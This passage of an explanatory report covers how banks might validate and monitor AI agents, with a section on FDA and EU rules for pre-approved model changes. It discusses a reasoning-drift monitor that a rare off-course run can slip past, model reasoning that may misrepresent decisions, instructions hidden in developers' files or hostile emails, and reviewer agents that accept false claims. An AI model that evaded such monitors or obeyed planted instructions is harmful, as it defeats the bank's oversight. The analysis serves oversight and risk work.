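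Dixon acknowledges that a missing state is a serious problem. In the case study, "crisis" seems to have covered several kinds of bad news that were not listed separately. If the complaints agent's list leaves out "this email is an attack", the agent has to divide its belief among wrong explanations, and better calibration can't fix that.

Filbry and colleagues offer a partial solution. They had models play Twenty Questions with no fixed list of animals, so each model dropped some candidates and added others after each answer. The researchers then compared the model's final probabilities with those implied by its own judgments of each separate answer. With reasoning switched on, one model stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. A validator could ask the complaints agent to list possible explanations for an email and check its reasoning the same way. But this would only test whether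 the agent is consistent, so an agent that wrongly assumes fraudsters are never polite could pass every time.

A bank would probably do better to apply the method to a few narrow judgments within the larger task, such as whether an email is trying to manipulate the agent. It could mix 50 known attacks into 1,000 test emails. Roughly 80% of the emails that the agent rates as about 80% likely to be attacks should actually be attacks. The bank would still need ordinary tests for the letters.

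### A graph of which agents rely on which

Belief tests examine one agent at a time. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose replacing the periodically updated inventory with software that also controls which agents may run. The software finds agents by scanning configuration files, then registers, tests and monitors them. An agent without a current "validated" status can't run. The software also suspends any agent whose instructions differ from the registered version.

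This would catch an employee who edits the complaints agent's instructions. It might miss the earlier problem of an agent that inherits new access through its author's login, because the configuration file would still list the same tools.

The inventory takes the form of a graph. Each node is an agent, and an arrow from one agent to another means that the second uses the first one's output or calls on it for help. Tools and data sources are not nodes. Tools count towards each agent's own risk score instead:

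R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the potential harm, rated from 1 to 10, and A is the level of autonomy, rated from 1 to 5. T is a weighted count of tools, capped at 20, in which a tool that can make an irreversible change counts ten times as much as one that only reads internal data. Agents that score 28.5 or more are in the top tier, and those that score at least 15.2 but below 28.5 are in the middle tier.

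The formula has a weakness. If a person approves every action, A is 1 and the highest possible score is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14. An agent that prepares wire transfers would therefore always be in the bottom tier, even if the approver barely looked at them.

Risk then passes along the arrows. An agent's composite score is:

Rᶜ = R + 15 × (failed agents upstream) + 5 × (blocked agents upstream)

"Upstream" includes indirect links. In the paper's example, the trading agent feeds the limit monitor, which feeds the data retriever, so the trading agent is upstream of both. Suppose the trading agent fails its test.

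| Agent | Own score | Added risk | Composite score | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading agent | 35.2 | None | 35.2 | Failed |
| Position-limit monitor | 20.0 | 15 for one failed agent | 35.0 | Blocked |
| Data retriever | 3.2 | 15 for one failed agent and 5 for one blocked agent | 23.2 | Blocked |

The composite score only shows how badly a failure affects each agent. To decide which agents to stop, the software uses a simpler rule and blocks any agent with a failed or blocked agent upstream. Narayanan and Nagaraj prove that this rule stops every agent downstream of a failure and no others.

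That rule makes sense for an agent that would act on bad data, but it could be dangerous here. The second agent checks whether the bank's trading positions exceed their limits, and the rule switches it off when the trading agent fails, which is when the bank urgently needs that check. In the full example, the agent that sends alerts about breached limits stops too. A bank would need to exempt safety checks or have a replacement ready.

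The graph also leaves out the language model that many agents share. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), two Federal Reserve economists, writing in a personal capacity, use illustrative numbers to model a fleet of agents built on one language model. They find that adding more agents does not reduce the risk of a shared fault. They also conclude that monitoring can't replace prevention when harm is irreversible, but this conclusion depends on the assumption that no review can intercept the action that causes it.

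Narayanan and Nagaraj have a separate rule for models that several agents share. When a supplier releases a new version, the software suspends each affected agent until it passes its tests again, with no exceptions in the top two tiers. A bank that relied on one model could have most of its important agents suspended on the same day, so it would need to keep the old version running during the tests.

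### Detecting drift in an agent's reasoning

Ordinary monitoring can miss a change in how an agent reaches its decisions. A lending agent might keep approving 73% of applications but start doing so for different reasons, which a fraudster could exploit. Narayanan and Nagaraj therefore monitor the reasoning an agent writes out before it acts.

Their software converts the text from each run into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The average over approved test runs becomes the baseline, or "Golden Path". A top-tier agent needs at least 500 such runs and a bottom-tier agent 50, and people must read at least a tenth of them. The software then averages the latest 100 live runs and calculates:

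D = 1 − cosine of the angle between the two averages

D is zero if the averages point in the same direction. For top-tier agents in the paper's simulation, the alarm threshold was about 0.02. If D passes the threshold, a person reviews some recent runs. If it passes 1.5 times the threshold, the software takes the agent offline and blocks everything downstream.

Because D is an average, it reveals general shifts well but can easily miss a rare disaster. If one run in 100 went completely off course, D would typically rise by less than 0.001, so the complaints agent could tell a customer about a money-laundering suspicion without setting off the alarm. The model's written reasoning may also misrepresent how it reached its answer, as the authors acknowledge.

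False alarms could also be a burden. The suggested rate for bottom-tier agents is 10% per monitoring period, so a bank with 20,000 such agents could expect about 2,000 false alarms each period.

The only test is a simulation of 17 invented agents, with no language model involved. When the trading agent failed, the software blocked the six agents downstream while the other ten kept running. The rule was already proved to work this way, so the result mostly confirms that the code is correct. The simulation also shifted the artificial reasoning data of the seven failed or blocked agents, and the monitor flagged all seven with no false alarms about the other ten. The shifts were large, at 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold, so the simulation doesn't show whether the monitor would detect a subtle change in a real agent.

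### Agent reliability profiles

A bank may need to explain an agent's limits to an examiner or another bank that has never seen its software. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes a standard document for explaining those limits. Hsu is a former acting head of the OCC. The project belongs to MLCommons, a nonprofit known for its AI hardware benchmarks.

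A profile claims that an agent works reliably within a boundary, which it describes on four axes:

- **Autonomy tier:** how much the agent does alone and who takes over when it can't continue. The tiers run from T0, in which the agent only reads or suggests, to T4, in which it acts without approval at the time.
- **Operational design domain:** the setting in which the agent works, including its task, data, customers and country.
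- **Action classes:** what the agent may and may not do, chosen from twelve classes that range from reading data to creating other agents.
- **Control envelope:** the safeguards around the agent, chosen from a catalogue of 55.

The draft includes two illustrative examples. One is an agent that helps analysts examine alerts about possible money laundering.

| Part of the profile | Entry |
|---|---|
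| Autonomy tier | T2: the agent recommends what to do with an alert, and an analyst approves before anything happens |
| Domain | Retail customers' transactions, only for "structuring" (splitting payments to avoid reporting limits) and rapid movement of funds |
| Permitted actions | Read case files, transactions and policies; draft a narrative; recommend an outcome |
| Prohibited actions | Close a case, file an official report, contact a customer or third party, freeze an account, share data outside the case |
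| Controls | Analyst approval, read-only access to customer data, a record that preserves the evidence |
| Minimum results | No attempted prohibited decision, filing or customer contact; no invented facts; correct data handling; reliable recognition of cases outside the domain |
| Not covered | Other kinds of laundering, terrorist financing, sanctions evasion, other countries |
| Expiry | One month, or earlier after a material change to the model, tools, controls or types of case |

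This is much more useful than an inventory entry such as "helps with money-laundering alerts". A manager who wants to use the agent for sanctions cases can see at once that nobody has tested it on those cases. But the example includes neither test results nor a standard for how reliably the agent must recognise cases outside its domain. "No invented facts" is also hard to establish. By the rule of thumb used earlier, an error rate of 1% would still be possible after 300 narratives without an invented fact.

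The domain test may be especially difficult. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* reports that recent models' stated confidence matches their accuracy better than before, but that they have not become better at telling which tasks they will fail. It also finds that agents which can solve a task often fail to do so consistently. An agent that succeeds in 80% of independent attempts has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 33% chance of succeeding in all five. Hsu and colleagues therefore call for repeated runs. They take their measures from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models and found that recent gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability.

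The evidence for a profile has three levels. At Level 1, the bank compiles the profile from its own documents and settings without running the agent. At Level 2, the bank tests the agent in its own environment. At Level 3, a qualified outsider runs the tests. The weakest axis sets the overall level, so an independent test of the agent's actions can't make up for untested controls.

An agent's autonomy tier depends on how its reviewers behave as well as on its settings. If analysts accept everything within seconds, as recorded in the approval log, a T2 agent becomes T3. The draft suggests adding harmless but wrong proposals to the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. This addresses the weakness in Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula, where any human approval puts an agent in the bottom tier.

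The complaints agent that sends letters after ten minutes doesn't fit any of the tiers well. It sends letters without the individual approval that T2 requires. Unlike a T3 agent, it doesn't ask for help when it is unsure, and unlike a T4 agent, it has no tested way to fail safely. It would probably get the label U, for "unprofiled", which means the bank should fix it, suspend it or formally accept the risk.

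### What makes a profile void

A profile normally becomes void if the bank moves the agent to a new domain, lets it take more consequential actions, removes an important control or gives it new access. New ways for agents to delegate work to one another also void it, as does any change to the model or surrounding software that could alter the behaviour the bank tested. The access rule covers the complaints agent whose login is given access to money-laundering files, provided the bank's systems link that login to the agent's profile.

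Almost any new version of a language model could change how an agent behaves, so supplier updates would cause many retests. Monthly expiry would add to the work, since a bank with 20,000 agents would need 240,000 renewals a year. This is feasible only if software does nearly all of them.

For platforms such as BNY's Eliza, Hsu and colleagues propose a separate profile of the platform. It would specify the most autonomy any agent can have, which actions the software makes impossible, and which data each session can reach. Agents on the platform would inherit these limits, and software could generate most of their Level 1 profiles. An outsider could verify the platform once instead of verifying every agent. However, a single breach of the platform's limits would void the profile of every agent that relies on them.

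### What each proposal would replace

The three proposals affect different parts of the model risk cycle, and none has a published trial on a deployed agent.

| Proposal | What it would replace | Data it needs | Testing so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon's belief tests | A single measure of performance in validation | A list of states, the agent's stated probabilities and later outcomes | A simulated portfolio with 18 decision periods |
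| Narayanan and Nagaraj's graph | The periodically updated inventory and scheduled monitoring | Configuration files, links between agents, test runs and logs of reasoning | A simulation of 17 invented agents |
| Hsu and colleagues' profiles | Free-text inventory entries, and approvals that last until the next review | Settings, permissions, approval logs and, above Level 1, test results | Two illustrative examples |

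Profiles look like the best place to start, because a bank with a central platform already has most of the data for Level 1. Even that level should reveal some problems, such as an agent that is documented as read-only but has permission to change records. The graph becomes more useful as agents begin to rely on one another, but it depends on a complete record of those links. If an employee pastes one agent's output into another, the link won't appear in any configuration file. Belief tests need the most preparation and suit the fewest agents, so a bank would reserve them for important judgments whose outcomes it can later check, such as whether a payment was fraudulent.

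The proposals could also work together. A profile could record which agents an agent depends on, and the graph software could suspend the profile when one of those agents fails. The bank would still need validators to choose the test cases and decide whether the results are good enough.

Hsu and colleagues plan to first check whether two institutions describe the same agent in the same words. They would then have institutions write Level 1 profiles for real agents and measure the effort. They could stop if the profiles take too much effort or don't help anyone make decisions.

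## An experiment on using AI agents to validate models

All three proposals would give validators more tests to run, and European banks' validation volumes were already growing by more than 10% a year. AI agents might do some of that work. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) describes an experiment to measure how much an agent would contribute to validation. So far, the experiment has used simple scripts in place of agents and tested only its scoring method. It shows how easily a bank could overrate an agent, but not whether agents are good validators.

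### Gains that come from the tests

Before an agent can help with validation, a bank has to digitise its documents, match each specification to the version of the model in use, and set up automated tests. Each of these steps can expose defects without any AI. If the bank then compares its new process with the old manual one, it credits the agent with all the improvement.

In a hypothetical example, a set of models contains 20 defects. Manual review finds 10, fixed automated tests find 15, and the same tests plus an agent find 16. The agent added only one defect to those the tests found, but it appears to have added six when the combined result is compared with manual review. The agent may also have described the other 15 in fluent prose, which would make it look even more useful.

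Earlier research left open how well AI agents can validate models. For *Agentic AI Systems Applied to tasks in Financial Services* (2025), Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan, who worked at the card company Discover, built one team of agents to develop models and another to validate them. The validation team checked documents against a modelling guide, rebuilt each model and tested it on distorted data. On a public dataset of loans, the distortion cut a model's accuracy from 93.4% to 79.1%. This is useful to know, but a short script could have found it. The researchers compared the development team with automated model-building software, but they did not compare the validation team with anything or plant defects to see which ones it caught.

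In one result from Okpala and colleagues, a card-approval model scored about 99.9% on every measure, which should have worried a validator. Its most important inputs included phone ownership and family size, which can't plausibly predict default so well, so the data probably leaked the outcome in some form. They instead took the model's steady performance on distorted data as a sign that it had captured the patterns well. Their agents ran on models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which are now far out of date.

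### Three workflows

Ahmadi Achachlouei's method compares three ways of working: a bank's current practice, a fixed workflow without a language model, and the same workflow with an agent added for one task. The difference between the first two is the gain from automation. To measure the gain from adding the agent, the bank freezes the fixed workflow and uses the same documents, tests and tools with and without the agent.

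The agent gets credit for detection only when it finds a fault that the fixed workflow has not reported. It may also save time by explaining a known fault or drafting the finding, but that benefit is measured separately as hours saved.

The agent also loses marks for reporting a harmless difference as a defect, asking for unnecessary evidence or accepting a developer's false claim. Challenging the claim in one paragraph but accepting it in another counts as accepting it. If the agent gives no valid answer, it is scored as having missed every fault in the file. Two independent validators would score the agent's unedited output.

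### Six files about one scorecard

The test material is six invented validation files of twelve records each, covering versions of one credit scorecard. The scorecard has a single input, the share of a credit limit that an applicant is using, which it sorts into three bands. Applicants who score at least 550 are accepted. Ahmadi Achachlouei planted the faults, so the right answers were known in advance.

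| File | Contents | Do the fixed tests report the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | The live scorecard uses the wrong weight for the highest band | Yes |
| Wrong boundary | Applicants at exactly 80% go into the wrong band, and the test plan never checks that value | Yes, both faults |
| Poor calibration | The developer calls the predictions acceptable, but one group had 45 defaults against 20 expected | No |
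| Missing evidence | A study of applicants' districts leaves out the effect on different groups | No |
| Clean | No fault | No fault to report |
| Clean with decoys | Three harmless changes | No fault to report |

The fixed tests run 40 inputs through the live scorecard and compare the results with the specification. With the wrong weight, an applicant using 90% of the limit scores 561 instead of the correct 536 and is accepted. By the scorecard's formula, this error lowers the applicant's predicted probability of default from 15.7% to 7.2%.

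The boundary fault is easier to miss because it raises an applicant's score by 11.5 points but leaves it below 550, so a test that compared only decisions would pass. Ordinary software is well suited to exact comparisons of this kind and can repeat them after every change.

To catch the other two faults, someone has to notice that a claim contradicts the data or that necessary evidence is missing. An agent might help with these.

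### Five scripted reviewers

Ahmadi Achachlouei wrote five scripted reviewers and scored them on all six files. The "ideal" reviewer gives the correct answers. The other four repeat what the fixed tests found, and three of them also have a bad habit written into their scripts.

| Scripted reviewer | Files judged correctly | Faults found | Faults beyond the fixed tests | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
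| Ideal | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | None |
| Repeats the tests | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | None |
| Also escalates every file | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 12 unnecessary actions |
| Also reports harmless differences | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 9 of 14 decoys reported as defects |
| Also believes the developer | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | All 3 false claims accepted |

The four flawed reviewers have identical scores on the ordinary measures, in the second and third columns. A bank that looked only at those measures would think each reviewer had found 60% of the faults, when none had found anything new. The second-column scores are probably tied because that measure depends only on whether a reviewer raised an alarm about a file. A reviewer that raises an alarm about everything is right about the four faulty files, and one that repeats the tests is also right about four, two faulty and two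 clean.

Next, Ahmadi Achachlouei extended the fixed workflow with a check that compares expected and actual defaults for each group, which caught the calibration fault. The reviewer that only repeats the tests now found four of the five faults, although nobody had changed it. Its contribution under the proposed method stayed at zero.

A bank could use the same procedure so that it doesn't keep paying an agent to find the same type of fault for years. When an agent finds a fault that a fixed test could catch, the bank writes the test and credits the agent with the discovery. The bank could even add a check for the missing district evidence to a checklist once somebody has thought of it.

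### How far this is from a bank

The experiment did not measure manual review, working time or actual costs. The scripted reviewers behaved as designed, so their scores show that the measures work, but not how often a real agent would repeat findings or raise false ones.

The files are also much simpler than a bank's. A real credit score has many inputs, and its documentation may run to hundreds of pages, with conflicting versions and unintended faults. None of the planted faults concerns the choice of training data, so the experiment leaves out problems such as a score trained only on applicants the bank had accepted. One person designed the scorecard, the faults, the reviewers and the marking rules, and AI wrote some of the code.

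Ahmadi Achachlouei is unusually frank about mistakes in the work. Earlier versions of the test software contained nine defects in total but passed all their own checks. Because of one defect, the software never ran the live scorecard it was supposed to test, so every comparison passed. Ahmadi Achachlouei now reintroduces such defects to see whether the checks catch them. Some hints that give away the answers can still get through, such as a change log that mentions a "superseded parameter table".

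A planned pilot would give a real agent 24 files from 12 independently written cases. The pilot would fail if fewer than 20 of the agent's answers were complete, or if validators typically needed more than 30 minutes to mark an answer. Even a perfect result would be limited evidence, because an agent with no failures in 12 independent cases could still have a failure rate of about 22%.

### How much time an agent must save

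An agent that finds nothing new could still pay for itself by saving time. The average number of staff hours it must save per validation is:

h* = (C ÷ N + c) ÷ r

C is the fixed cost of the agent, N the number of validations that share it, c the extra cost of each validation excluding staff time, and r the hourly cost of staff. In the paper's example, C is $100,000, c is $100 and r is $150. The agent must then save 67 hours per validation if the bank does 10 validations, and 14 hours if it does 50. These savings must be net of the time people spend checking and correcting the agent's work.

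Under this formula, the more self-service agents a bank reviews, the less time the validation agent has to save on each one, but this benefit is limited. If a bank used the validation agent on 20,000 small agents at the same prices, the required saving would fall to 0.7 hours, or 42 minutes, per review. But if a person takes only an hour to do each review, the validation agent would have to do most of it unaided. At that scale, the $100 cost per review matters far more than the fixed cost.

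### A comparison that used a real language model

A study from the drug industry made a similar comparison with a real model. In *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation*, Lu, Zheng and Han (2026) tested software that looks for errors in the tables of clinical trial reports. Ordinary code does all the arithmetic. An optional language model only works out what each row and column means, so the code can apply the right check.

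The researchers planted 15 errors in each of ten invented reports. When the tables used standard labels, the fixed checks found every error and the language model added nothing. When the researchers reworded the labels, the results were very different:

| Method, with reworded labels | Share of planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Statisticians, without AI | 47% |
| Fixed checks, exact labels only | 53% |
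| Fixed checks, similar spellings allowed | 59% |
| Fixed checks with a language model | 99% |

The last method beat the statisticians by about 53 percentage points. Fixed checks without a language model account for 12 of those points, and the language model for about 40. The language model's contribution came from reading the labels, so a company that enforced standard labels might not need it, though a bank can impose a template on its own developers more easily than on its suppliers.

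The comparison is somewhat unfair to the statisticians, who could stop after 15 minutes and were asked to spend no more than an hour. The planted errors were also all of types that the fixed checks were built to catch. Lu and colleagues therefore show that a language model can help existing checks work on untidy documents, but not that it can find faults nobody has written a check for.

### Is an AI reviewer independent?

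Even a validation agent that belongs to the second line may overlook the same faults as the developers if they used the same language model to write their code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that two models from one family are not independent checks, especially when the reviewer has only the code and no separate statement of what the code should do. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of faults would together miss 4% if their misses were independent, but 20% if they had identical blind spots.

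In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a Claude model. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 64 errors. One review by that model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 85. But GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer, since two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair. The evidence is also weak because the same-model reviews can't be checked against their original output. Using another company's model is a sensible precaution, but the mixed pair still missed 65 errors.

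Human reviewers may also become less independent if they all consult AI. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) measured how often reviewers of the same paper at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, raised the same problems. The overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. It was higher between two reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written or AI-edited than between two unflagged reviews of the same paper. This doesn't prove that AI caused the rise, and overlap also grew among unflagged reviews. Still, a bank that assigns two validators to an important model should check whether both use the same chatbot.

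Developers write much of what the agent reads when it validates their models. A hostile developer could hide an instruction in a file, and an honest one could mislead the agent by confidently describing poor predictions as acceptable. Ahmadi Achachlouei's design treats developers' documents as evidence and never as instructions, but the published software does not yet enforce that rule on an agent.

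### Effective challenge and the agent's own controls

Effective challenge also requires an incentive to search for flaws, according to Nagaraj and Lee. A human validator may keep looking because missing a fault would be embarrassing. How hard an AI agent looks depends on its model, instructions and budget. In Ahmadi Achachlouei's example, each run is limited to five minutes, 16 tool uses and $5.

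Small changes to an agent's instructions can greatly affect its results. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that two older models caught only a small fraction of 145 errors planted in research papers. Adding one sentence that told them to verify the content roughly doubled the number they found. A bank should therefore retest a validation agent after even a minor edit to its prompt.

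An agent also has no standing of its own. The Federal Reserve's April guidance describes effective challenge as the work of "individuals". It gives more weight to the rigour of a review than to the organisational structure behind it, which leaves room for an agent to do some of the analysis. But a person has to tell the head of card lending that the launch must wait, and understand the finding well enough to defend it.

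Ahmadi Achachlouei would let the agent propose findings and tests but not decide how serious a fault is, waive a test or approve a model. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) similarly argues that a language model used as a judge in finance should be controlled, auditable and subordinate to the purpose of the validation. These limits don't help much if the human validator signs whatever the agent drafts. The bank could also use planted faults to check for this, if it recorded the agent's misses separately from the validator's.

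The validation agent needs an owner, an inventory entry and a risk tier like any other agent, even though the US guidance covers the scorecard it checks and not the agent itself. The bank should not put the agent in a low tier just because it only writes text, since that text could lead a validator to accept a faulty scorecard, and the fault could affect every applicant. Keeping the fixed workflow able to run without the agent limits the damage, because the bank can suspend the agent after a supplier's update and continue validating models while retesting it.

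## Approving changes in advance: medical devices and the EU AI Act

A bank that retests an agent after every supplier update has to go through approval again each time. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can instead approve a set of future changes together with the device, so the manufacturer can make them later without applying again. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, contains a similar rule.

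A US manufacturer normally needs new permission before it changes a device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This discourages updates to software that could improve with each year's data. *AEGIS* reports that the FDA had authorised over 1,500 devices with machine learning by June 2026, and that manufacturers generally lock their models after authorisation. A locked model's performance can still drift as patients and scanners change. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve changes in advance.

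### The three parts of a plan

The manufacturer describes the future changes in a predetermined change control plan, which it submits with the device. The FDA explained what a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and issued the current edition in August 2025. This guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer must follow its own plan once the FDA has authorised it.

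One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that watches patients' heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen in intensive care and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original model catches 90% of unstable patients and the plan allows a loss of up to two percentage points. The plan would have three parts:

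- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists each specific change, here retraining on more data from the same kinds of signals. It also states how often it expects to update the model, whether people or software will release the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
- **Modification protocol.** The manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, and sets the pass mark in advance. The new monitor must produce significantly fewer false alarms and stay within two points of the original 90%. Developers must not have access to the test data.
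- **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. Fewer false alarms might help nurses respond faster to real ones, but the retrained model might miss more patients in some group.

The two-point limit is a non-inferiority margin, which means the test must rule out any larger loss. Suppose the new version catches 89.5% of unstable patients, half a point less than the original. If the uncertainty is one point either way, the version passes because the true loss could be as much as 1.5 points, which is within the limit. The same score fails if the uncertainty is three points, since the loss could then be as much as 3.5 points.

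The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version, which guards against the gradual decline that concerned Britain's PRA. If a version fails, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release that version. It may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

Recording failures matters because repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. If a version has lost exactly two points, a test at the usual 5% significance level will pass it about one time in 20. A manufacturer that tested an equally poor version every month, with fresh test data each time, would have a 46% chance of at least one pass within a year (1 − 0.95^12). *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) points out that a plan describes versions that don't exist yet, so it matters how often the retraining method produces a bad one. Neither the FDA nor the EU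 explicitly asks manufacturers for that failure rate.

### Changes that need a new submission

Even an improvement can fall outside a plan. In the FDA's example, the retrained monitor turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise this because the plan contains no tests for prediction.

A plan must keep the device within its intended use. In an FDA example, the manufacturer of skin-lesion software for doctors may extend the software to new smartphones whose cameras meet the specifications in its plan. The manufacturer needs a new submission, however, to use thermal cameras or to offer a version to patients.

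The manufacturer also has to make a listed change in the way it promised. In another example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, but has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding which answers are correct) from the one in its protocol. The company needs a new submission even though the retraining was on the list. Changing the plan itself generally requires one too. A company that sells a device that departs from its plan risks having the product seized or facing a court order.

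### A lung-scan device that used its plan

Fibresolve, made by the US company Imvaria, analyses chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. It gives doctors a yes-or-no result to consider alongside other evidence. The FDA authorised the device in 2024, and in November 2025 it cleared a plan that lets Imvaria alter the model's architecture, train it on new data, and add inputs other than the scan (FDA, 2025).

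Imvaria has since used the plan to develop a second version. It combines the original model with a new one that also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these details is missing, the software uses only the original model. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The plan set a non-inferiority margin of ten percentage points.

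| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without it whom it correctly ruled out | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Both intervals stay well above −10, so version 2 passed. The gain of three patients in each group could be chance, but the plan did not require an improvement. The margin is generous, since a true loss of just under ten points would mean missing about eight more of the 83 patients. But the plan also required version 2 to identify significantly more than 30% of patients with the disease and rule out significantly more than 80% of those without it. These fixed minimums limit how far a series of updates could lower the device's accuracy.

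The test has two weaknesses. Several of the researchers work for Imvaria, and the 300 patients are the same ones the company used to test version 1. Reusing them makes the comparison precise and saves the cost of a new study. But developers who know how version 1 performed on these patients might make choices that suit this group, even without training on its scans. The FDA asks manufacturers that reuse test data how they will prevent this.

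Under the plan, Imvaria has to keep the original input, so a version that worked without a chest scan would need a new submission. A version for children or for diagnosing a different lung disease would also need one, because the FDA authorised the device only for this disease and for patients over 22.

### Few devices have plans

Most manufacturers do not use this option. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who found plans for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. The FDA authorised the first of these 43 in the third quarter of 2023.

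The public also can't see every part of these plans. Dabek and colleagues found a list of modifications for 90% of the plans, a modification protocol for 83% and an impact assessment for 72%. The researchers worked from FDA databases, so some of the missing parts may exist in confidential submissions.

The figures Eglovitch reports are not broken down by type of change. The FDA considers three types potentially suitable for approval in advance: improvements in measured performance, such as those from retraining; new sources or types of input, such as another scanner; and limited changes in use, such as better performance for a group of patients the device already covers. Fibresolve's plan includes the first two.

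Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers have not yet been identified. One reason may be that the FDA did not finalise its guidance until December 2024. Another is that a manufacturer has to know in advance what it will want to change. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that developers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate their changes when they apply. This will be harder for a bank that uses a vendor's model than for a company that builds its own.

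### The EU's rule on planned changes

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must complete a conformity assessment before putting the system on the market. The assessment checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those for data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Most medical AI is high-risk, and so is AI that scores individuals' creditworthiness.

A new assessment is required after a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that if a system keeps learning after it goes on the market, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

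A lender that retrains its credit-scoring model every quarter can continue without a new assessment if it documented the retraining method, the permitted data and the minimum accuracy at the first assessment. It does need a new assessment if it starts using the score to screen job applicants, because the purpose has changed.

The Act does not specify how much detail the provider must give. A lender might write only that it will "retrain the model as needed to maintain accuracy", which is far less detail than the FDA expects in a protocol. It is also unclear how the exception applies to agents. A rented language model usually doesn't learn between releases, so an agent built on it may not be a system that "continues to learn". A bank could rely on the general definition, which excludes planned changes, but an assessor might not accept "the supplier will release new versions" as a plan.

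A company that buys a high-risk system and substantially modifies it becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. A bank could therefore take on these duties by altering a credit-scoring product it had bought.

None of this applies yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that amendments delaying many of the high-risk rules were in force by late July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the start date for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and essential services, which include credit scoring, moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the rules now apply from August 2, 2028.

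Even if the AI Act allows an update to a medical device, the EU's separate law on medical devices may still require a new assessment. A proposed reform of that law would introduce plans like the FDA's.

### Could a plan cover the refund agent?

The refund agent in the earlier tiering example is unlikely to be high-risk under the EU AI Act, and no US regulator approves such agents in advance. But a bank could use the method internally. Its second line would approve the agent along with a plan that lists permitted changes and the tests they must pass. The business team could then make those changes once they passed the tests.

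Suppose part of the agent is a small model, trained on past complaints, that estimates whether the bank charged a card fee by mistake. Retraining this model every quarter fits the FDA's method well because the task and the type of data stay the same, and staff can establish the right answers for a set of test complaints.

The test set has to be fairly large. Suppose the plan allows the rate of wrong decisions to rise by less than one percentage point, and the old and new versions are equally accurate but disagree on 3% of complaints. The new version has only about a 57% chance of passing with 1,000 test complaints, but about a 98% chance with 4,000. If a person needs five minutes to work out the right answer for each complaint, preparing 4,000 takes 333 hours. The bank can reuse the set, but it should add recent complaints and keep the answers away from the developers.

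Replacing the language model is much harder to approve in advance. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) treats change control plans as the key regulatory mechanism for medical agents that keep changing after approval. But *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that a plan is not blanket permission for "unrestricted model replacement". The warning is justified for most agents, because a new general-purpose model could change which records the agent looks up, how it words a refusal and whether it obeys an instruction hidden in a hostile email. The bank can't describe these changes in advance, because even the supplier may not know about them.

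Fibresolve's plan does allow a new model architecture, but Imvaria builds the model itself, and the device gives only a yes-or-no result, which researchers can compare with a known diagnosis. The bank could make its agent more like Fibresolve by limiting the language model to refunding, refusing or referring the complaint to a person, and by basing letters on fixed templates. The bank's plan could then include new versions of the same supplier's model. If the agent writes its own letters, a validator should review each new model before release.

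The bank might want a second language model to grade those letters, but it would have to test the grader too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on plans sets no validation thresholds for language models used as judges. In a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA is still asking how to evaluate an AI agent that supervises another system.

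A plan for the refund agent might look like this:

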